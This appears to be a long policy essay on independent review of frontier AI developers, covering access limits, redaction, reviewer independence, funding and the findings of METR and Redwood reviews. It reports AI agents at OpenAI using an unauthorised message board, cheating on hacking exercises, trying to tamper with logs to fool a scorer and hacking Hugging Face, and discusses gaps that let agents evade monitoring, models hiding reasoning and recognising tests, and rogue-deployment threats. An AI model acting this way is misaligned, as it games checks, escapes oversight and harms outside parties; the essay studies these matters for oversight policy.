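Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on its limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

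Von Arx argued that employees help reviewers find their blind spots, and the sampling example shows how much that can matter. A developer that chooses whom reviewers may talk to is choosing part of the sample, even if it doesn't interfere with the files. Larkfield, for example, might allow interviews with twelve honest, well-informed engineers, none of whom worked on the team that skipped the approvals.

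OpenAI's rule that staff accounts must be confirmed has a similar effect. Suppose an engineer tells the reviewer about the four missing approvals. The reviewer can publish this only if she finds the gaps in the records or the company formally confirms the account. If Larkfield refuses and the records are unclear, she can report the refusal and explain how it limits her conclusions, but her readers won't learn what the engineer said. There is a fair reason for such a rule, since an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour, and the company should have a chance to correct the facts. But the company could do that by replying in the same report.

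OpenAI has told its critics that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurances, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, which she described as the most important ones for assessing key safety claims.

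The access to training data and model versions goes well beyond what METR had in June, but the terms fall short of the "employee-like" access Altman promised, because they include a list of permitted colleagues and exclude internal messages. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but reached the same conclusion. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Apollo has called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. A fair test of that will be whether OpenAI removes the approved list in the next phase, once it has seen how the assessors handle its information.

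A wider list may not be enough if staff are afraid to talk. One of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October said they were. Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the METR team as colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such encouragement is easy to give, and employees may believe it more once someone has given reviewers bad news and kept their job.

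### What readers get to see

Reviewers may see a great deal while the public sees little of it. In another pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, Redwood and METR examined the company's monitoring of its agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers could not tell whether a missing detail was unimportant or confidential. Under the November terms, Apollo can at least tell readers that information was redacted.

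Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how redaction works when a reviewer can describe it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

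METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It read a private version of Anthropic's report for its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which describes every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Such descriptions help, though METR acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research down. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about whether the acceleration will continue.

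The right to redact anything non-public was also much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR staff had been working on the assessment for months, so an older agreement may have governed it. The next report will be better evidence of how much the October terms have changed.

Whether readers need to see the evidence depends on the question. Apollo Research describes an arrangement in which an outsider inspects sensitive material and reports only the conclusion. This suits questions with clear answers. If a trusted reviewer has checked all 200 of Larkfield's decisions and states that 4 lacked approval, few people need to read the files.

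It works much less well for questions about misbehaving AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks safety standards cannot develop if everyone must rely on private judgement. METR's experience supports her, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When experts can reasonably interpret the same data differently, a single team's conclusion is weaker evidence, even if the team is honest.

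Publishing the full report would give rivals the research secrets that Anthropic wanted to protect, and helping rivals move faster could increase the danger. As a compromise, a second qualified team or a government office could read the report in confidence and publish whether it agrees with the conclusion. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would learn how much the conclusion depends on who interprets that evidence.

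### Keeping the secrets safe

Developers fear that an embedded reviewer will take what she has learned to a rival, or that someone will steal it from her. Onsite reviewers can also learn secrets by accident, for example by overhearing a discussion of the next product. Charnock and colleagues accept that this makes embedded assessments riskier for intellectual property than remote tests. But they think a developer can protect its most sensitive systems better with a reviewer on its premises, because it does not have to send anything out or allow outside connections.

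Suggested safeguards include vetting reviewers, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take offsite. A contract can also require reviewers to wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI used strict controls in its summer pilot with METR and Redwood. Each nonprofit sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied both. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

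With these controls, a reviewer can read records or send requests to the model without adding much risk. Examining the model's internal workings is riskier because it requires access to the weights or data derived from them, but the analysis software can run on the developer's computers and return only the results.

The same information can be crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Controls on laptops do not solve that problem. Model architecture, which Anthropic keeps closed even to METR, may be an example. Suppose a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A rival would like to know how the design works, and a reviewer would need to know about it because it could make monitoring written reasoning much less useful. Anthropic could tell METR about that effect without handing over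 the design, but METR would then have to take the company's word for it, which is the problem embedded assessment should solve.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both reviewers and developers. If Larkfield learns the questions in a biology test, it can train the model on them, and the next score will mean little. Embedding reviewers in the company can make the questions harder to protect, because a company that issues the reviewers' laptops can usually inspect them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also call for safeguards that protect evaluators as well as the developer's data. One simple safeguard would be for reviewers to keep unused questions on their own computers until the day of the test and write new ones afterwards.

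Supervision can also defeat the purpose of a visit. An escort can protect the company's files by watching the reviewer's screen, but an escort in an interview room would hear which engineer complained about the four missing approvals. METR's request for private interviews is therefore compatible with tight security, as long as the developer supervises only the handling of files. An engineer at Larkfield might still mention a trade secret in private, but a confidentiality agreement and a review of the draft for narrow categories of secrets would cover most of that risk.

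Apart from theft, developers may worry that reviewers will discover improprieties that damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit, as Charnock and colleagues mention. California's suit against OpenAI makes that worry realistic, and procedures for publication and legally compelled disclosure can reduce the uncertainty. But a developer should not be able to call such information a security risk. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will have trouble enforcing that promise if it cannot see what OpenAI withheld, so it should at least get a list of the items OpenAI refused to share, with a reason for each.

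## Can reviewers be independent of the developer that admits or pays them?

If Apollo complained publicly about what OpenAI withheld, OpenAI could let the four months run out and invite someone else next time. Even an honest reviewer who hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to raise doubts privately instead of publishing them, or to accept an explanation instead of asking for another test.

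A developer that chooses its own reviewer can influence the result before the review begins, even if the reviewer is honest. Suppose ten honest firms could judge whether Larkfield's filter is good enough. Seven would fail it because it misses most dangerous requests in Spanish. The other three would pass it because they think the English result matters more. Larkfield talks to several firms, likes what it hears from one of the three, and hires it. That firm reports exactly what it believes, but most of the other firms would have disagreed, and the public can't know that.

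Tech Policy Press describes several ties that can make an assessor less critical of a developer. She may rely on repeat contracts from that developer or hope to work there later. If she used to work there, she may still own shares that she can't yet sell.

### Money and access

A reviewer that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR takes no payment from developers, but it disclosed in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

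SecureBio had little of that power when it tested OpenAI's Astra before release. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to five days and narrowed its work to fit, but got only four. It disclosed all this, so readers can discount the result.

Under its November programme, OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team in many cases, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The terms differ between organisations, so an assessor that pushes hard for better access can see that a rival accepted less.

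A reviewer's income from a developer is a poor measure of how much it depends on that developer. An accounting firm that earns 1 per cent of its revenue from Larkfield could lose the client without much trouble, but a nonprofit that takes no money from Larkfield and does half its research on Larkfield's unreleased models would lose much more if Larkfield withdrew access.

### The Gujarat experiment

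The best evidence on changing who picks and pays the reviewer comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and the researchers estimated that proper measurements at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

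The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups.

| | Control group (240 plants) | Treatment group (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
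| Rechecks | None that auditors expected | Independent technicians repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

To compare the groups, the researchers also sent technicians to a sample of control plants near the end of the second year. The results for particulate matter, an air pollutant, were especially bad. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of the control plants as within the limit, including 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The technicians found 59 per cent over the limit.

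Many audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the treatment group than in the control group. The difference therefore came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own result is more hopeful, since auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. They did not become fully truthful, though, and too many particulate readings in the treatment group still fell just below the limit.

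About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the control plants. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although other samples from the same plants suggest those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

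The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time, but it did so less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was only slightly over. More honest audits led plants to clean up where the regulator was likely to act on a reported violation.

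The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues explain why each part depends on the others. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and change nothing. Rechecks would achieve less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

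Applying this to AI requires some caution. The lesson carries over best to compliance reviews, where a second reviewer can check the same dates and signatures, much as two technicians can measure the same chimney and expect similar numbers. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, far more than could examine a frontier developer. A new reviewer would need months to understand a company like Larkfield, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of her time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn.

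The experiment also provides little evidence about how depending on a developer for access affects reviewers. State law required the plants to submit audits, but each year about three in ten plants in both groups failed to do so. Some said the rules did not cover them. Changing how auditors were paid did not get those plants to submit audits.

### Enron's auditor and the reforms that followed

Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. If it had audited strictly, it could have lost both the auditing and the consulting work.

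The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, restricted the other services an audit firm may sell to a company it audits, required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate, and created a public overseer of auditors (InsuranceNewsNet, *Is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Working?*). Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposal for AI on that overseer. The Act also moved control of the auditor from a company's managers to an independent committee of its board (Ernst & Young, *At ten year anniversary of Sarbanes-Oxley corporate governance is stronger*, 2012). The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

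Ernst & Young credited the Act with better audits, but it is one of the firms the Act regulates. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, provides more independent evidence. The overseer's inspections reached different auditors and companies at different times, so the researchers could compare markets before and after. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once public oversight began. They apparently believed the figures more, although this doesn't directly show that the figures became more accurate.

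The evidence on the Act as a whole is less clear. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers. Surveys of informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved. The direct costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller companies, though they declined over time. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review found that many of the harms critics had predicted did not occur, but an overall benefit was hard to show. The Act changed many things at once for most listed companies, so researchers have few companies to compare them with.

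An overseer can lose its independence too. Each year the American audit overseer, the PCAOB, must inspect any firm that audits 100 or more companies and publish a report, which in practice covers six firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (September 2026) asked whether the PCAOB's new board or the Securities and Exchange Commission was trying to soften the findings about the largest firms. According to the post, pressure from the inspections has greatly improved audits since the Act, so a softer approach could undo some of that improvement.

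### Who pays AI evaluators

METR and Apollo Research, the two best-known evaluators, take opposite positions on payment. METR relies mostly on donations and refuses them from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It accepts what it describes as significant free use of developers' models.

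METR can now afford to refuse fees. CNBC reports that donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Few other evaluators could raise that much. Donors also have their own views, and a foundation that is alarmed about AI might prefer alarming findings, but METR relies on many donors, which limits what any one of them could demand.

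Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, and in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) it asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation. These rules remove the most direct incentives to favour a developer, but Apollo would still lose income if a paying developer did not renew its contract.

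For-profit evaluators are also growing. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific work, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Its investors presumably expect it to keep growing, which gives a firm like this another reason to avoid losing large customers.

Anthropic has the arrangement most like Arthur Andersen's. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company to test safeguards and assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this. NPR points out that Accenture also has a separate business promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies, which could suffer if a report damaged confidence in those tools. The two companies' press releases didn't address the conflict. There is no sign that it has affected Faculty's work, but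 a ban on reviewers selling other services to the companies they review is meant to spare readers that doubt. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Personal ties are harder to ban. METR disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. If every reviewer with a friend at a developer had to stand aside, there might be nobody left who understood its model. METR has adopted a conflict policy that weighs the need for a reviewer's skills against possible bias, which is sensible as long as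 readers learn about the ties that remain.

A cooling-off period would protect the public by making a reviewer wait before taking a job at a developer she had assessed. Apollo's published norms do not include one. Contracts for embedded reviewers sometimes require them to wait before joining a competitor, but that protects the developer's secrets. A cooling-off period would make reviewing a less attractive career in a field already short of people, so the reviewer's employer might have to pay her for the waiting time.

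### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees around the beginning of October 2026, all of whom worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

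Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She wrote that she had previously had access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

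OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had each broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a serious breach of trust that the researchers' public letter had not mentioned. OpenAI said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside assessors and on keeping models' behaviour monitorable. It did not publish its evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. METR declined to comment.

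The two accounts may be at least partly compatible, since an employee can break a rule that a company enforces more strictly against people who talk to outsiders. Checking whether this happened would require comparing how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who had no contact with evaluators, and only OpenAI has those records.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. That did not happen. METR was among the four organisations in the November programme, though with a narrower role than it had proposed. The dismissals may have a longer-lasting effect on what other staff tell assessors. An engineer who doesn't know why Korbak lost his job can't tell which conversations with an assessor are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty with a written list of what staff may share. It could also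 have someone outside management review any decision to dismiss an employee who deals with assessors.

### Legal protection for staff and researchers

California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. An engineer at Larkfield with good grounds for such a report could therefore take it to the attorney general. SB 53 does not protect her in the same way if she tells a private evaluator, so unless another law applies, she has to rely on Larkfield's permission. The staff best placed to help a reviewer may therefore be safer reporting to the attorney general.

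Contracts can also keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, from its standard exit agreements. It released former employees from existing clauses unless the clause bound both sides, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). It also said it had never taken back vested shares from people who refused to sign, and never would.

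Researchers who test a public model without an invitation face a different risk, because the developer may sue them or close their accounts. At an October 2024 workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, many speakers supported "safe harbours" for such work. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules, and a technical one would stop companies from blocking their accounts. Freedom to Tinker reports that software security already has legal protections, rewards for finding flaws and established ways to report them, but general-purpose AI does not. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was often unclear whom to tell when a flaw affected both a model's developer and companies with products built on the model.

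A safe harbour would let someone publish the weakness in Larkfield's Spanish filter without asking Larkfield first. It is one of the few ways to examine a developer without anyone having to pay for or approve the work. The rules would need to keep dangerous details private until the company had a chance to fix the filter. Researchers would still see only the public product, so a safe harbour can't replace access to internal records.

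### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund that picks and pays reviewers | The developer's choice of reviewer, direct fees and renewals | Access and later jobs; developers may stop contributing |
| Random assignment, or assignment by a regulator | The developer's choice of reviewer and renewals | Access and later jobs; also fees, if the developer still sets them |
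| Rechecks by a second team | None, but a lenient report becomes riskier | All of it, and the second team needs access too |
| Public funding | Fees | Access and later jobs; the government gains influence |
| Liability for careless reviewers | None, but carelessness becomes more expensive | All of it |

Tech Policy Press published a proposal in July 2025 for a pooled fund to pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. If five companies contributed equally and one withdrew in protest, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, whereas a reviewer paid directly by that company would lose the whole contract. Pooling is a real improvement, but the companies could still threaten to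 leave together unless a law required them to pay.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were enough auditors. If only two teams in the world can judge Larkfield's biology tests, the company can get to know both. Larkfield could also undo a random assignment by rejecting individual reviewers on security grounds. It should have to give a written reason for each rejection, and someone else should be able to overrule it.

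Rechecks of AI reviews need a different design from the one used in Gujarat. An auditor there took many readings, each with a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, so some of her work was likely to be checked. At the same rate, a team that reviews one developer a year would go unchecked in four years out of five. It would be better for a second team to repeat a fifth of every review, for instance by re-examining the files on 20 of Larkfield's 100 internal decisions.

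Public funding frees a reviewer from depending on the developer's money, but it does not secure access, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Claude Mythos 5.1. Securing access requires a legal right to it, like the European Commission's.

Liability suits some failures better than others. A reviewer who claims to have tested the filter in Spanish when she hasn't should be liable. But a small nonprofit could never cover the damage from a major disaster, and if it could lose everything over an honest mistake, it might fill its reports with qualifications. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the reviewer did the work she claimed and disclosed her conflicts of interest.

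None of these remedies stops a reviewer from hoping for a job at Larkfield. A cooling-off period reduces the temptation, as would better pay and more secure careers for reviewers, which a pooled fund or a government could provide.

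## Do outside reviews find problems and change decisions?

Even a reviewer with no ties to Larkfield would be of little use if she found nothing new to the staff or if the company ignored her findings. By December 2026, outsiders had completed about ten substantial reviews of real developers. METR did most of them, many at Anthropic, so the results may not hold for other reviewers or for companies that cooperate less.

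### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts, along with further evidence that Anthropic provided on request, in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with the conclusion and thought the redactions were justified, but found parts of the reasoning overconfident. For example, Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks, and doubted that the claim applied to simple thoughts such as noticing a test. If a model can keep such thoughts out of the text it writes while working, monitoring that text is less reliable. Anthropic revised its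 report several times during the review.

A later report covered Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore came too late to influence the model's release.

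METR was more critical in May. It concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not support the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Part of that evidence was a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

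METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because METR's own tests of the model supported it and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, but the updated text of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* repeats the verdict of inadequate support. Inadequate support matters even when the conclusion is correct. If Larkfield's risk staff rate a danger as low because of a poor survey, the same survey may well produce the same rating after the danger has grown.

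In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that section in October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR criticised the method but agreed that the risk was low.

In November METR reviewed the section on automated research. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Under Anthropic's policy, one way to reach the threshold for automated research is a doubling of progress that was plausibly caused by automation. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

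The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence was not false, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed that out.

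Anthropic also found one serious problem itself. In the August report, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it revised its earlier assessment of that danger. None of the risk report reviews in METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, covers the chapter on those weapons. METR could therefore have been right about everything it examined without catching the gap.

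### A warning about agents, then the attack on Hugging Face

Most reviews cover one company, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies could turn against them. It concluded, in the words of its *Progress Report* (2026), that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

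About two months later, OpenAI's agents did something similar. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with each agent in its own closed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them began to use an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had worked out how to cheat on the exercises. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheated answers, including by trying to tamper with logs, and hacked Hugging Face in the process. METR had not predicted this particular attack, which started in a test rather than in the company's everyday work. It had warned of the general danger, but the warning did not prevent the attack.

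OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* explains that they could examine events from 26 June to 13 July and spent most of their time on the last week. The scope excluded earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and repairs. The investigators could describe how the agents had behaved, and they published previously unreleased figures, but because of these limits they could not tell the public whether OpenAI had fixed the causes.

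They also had far too little time to read the records themselves. If all three had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had 144 hours for about 1,200 agents, or roughly seven minutes per agent, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said there were no good methods yet for understanding what many agents are doing when they work together.

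More staff would help, but probably not enough, because a developer can run thousands of agents for the price of a few investigators. Outsiders will have to rely on AI to sort the records, and they need a way to estimate how much it misses. For example, people could read a random sample of the records in full and compare their findings with the AI's. If human readers at Larkfield found 20 suspicious episodes in the sample and the AI had flagged 12 of them, the reviewer could report that the AI had missed about 40 per cent.

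### Tests of monitoring systems

Two other exercises tested the software meant to catch misbehaving agents. For METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in early 2026, the company gave the tester substantial access to internal systems and made staff available for questions. METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed, and none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

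METR and Redwood's three-week pilot at OpenAI began on 21 July, eight days after the end of the attack on Hugging Face that the investigators studied. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. The rest would have gone unwatched however well the monitoring software worked.

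OpenAI told the reviewers, METR and Redwood, that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but CNA reports that they had not verified this. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. By the time the public summary appeared on 22 October, the system it described had changed by an unknown amount. Repeating the original attacks would have shown whether the fixes worked, and would probably have taken much less time than finding the weaknesses.

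Government testers have had similar success. In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker and discovered otherwise only after more analysis, which a team with only a few days might not have done.

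In all three tests, a few outsiders with inside or early access found weaknesses that the developer's staff had apparently missed. This is good evidence that outside reviewers can find problems in a company's safeguards. It doesn't show that they are better at this than the company's own staff, because nobody has published a comparison in which both groups had the same time and access.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

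METR's longest review examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index, published by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

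METR's estimate depends partly on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's early scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

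METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow progress over the next year. It found no significant ones, but its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic supplied more detail. If the review had ended after three weeks, METR might have published a different conclusion with about as much confidence.

METR's findings did not much surprise Anthropic. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reviewers were more surprised, since Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A review like this can be very valuable to the public even if the developer learns almost nothing from it, because legislators need to know the pace of progress to decide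 how soon to act.

McCandlish said the review was separate from the embedded assessments that developers promised in September and had begun well before them. Those assessments are too new to judge. Apollo Research's four-month assessment at OpenAI, for instance, cannot end before mid-March 2027.

### Why a good test result proves little

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 concerned models that recognise tests. Suppose Larkfield's model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real tasks, and a reviewer gives it 100 test tasks. If the model can't tell tests from real work, the chance that she sees at least one misdeed is

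1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

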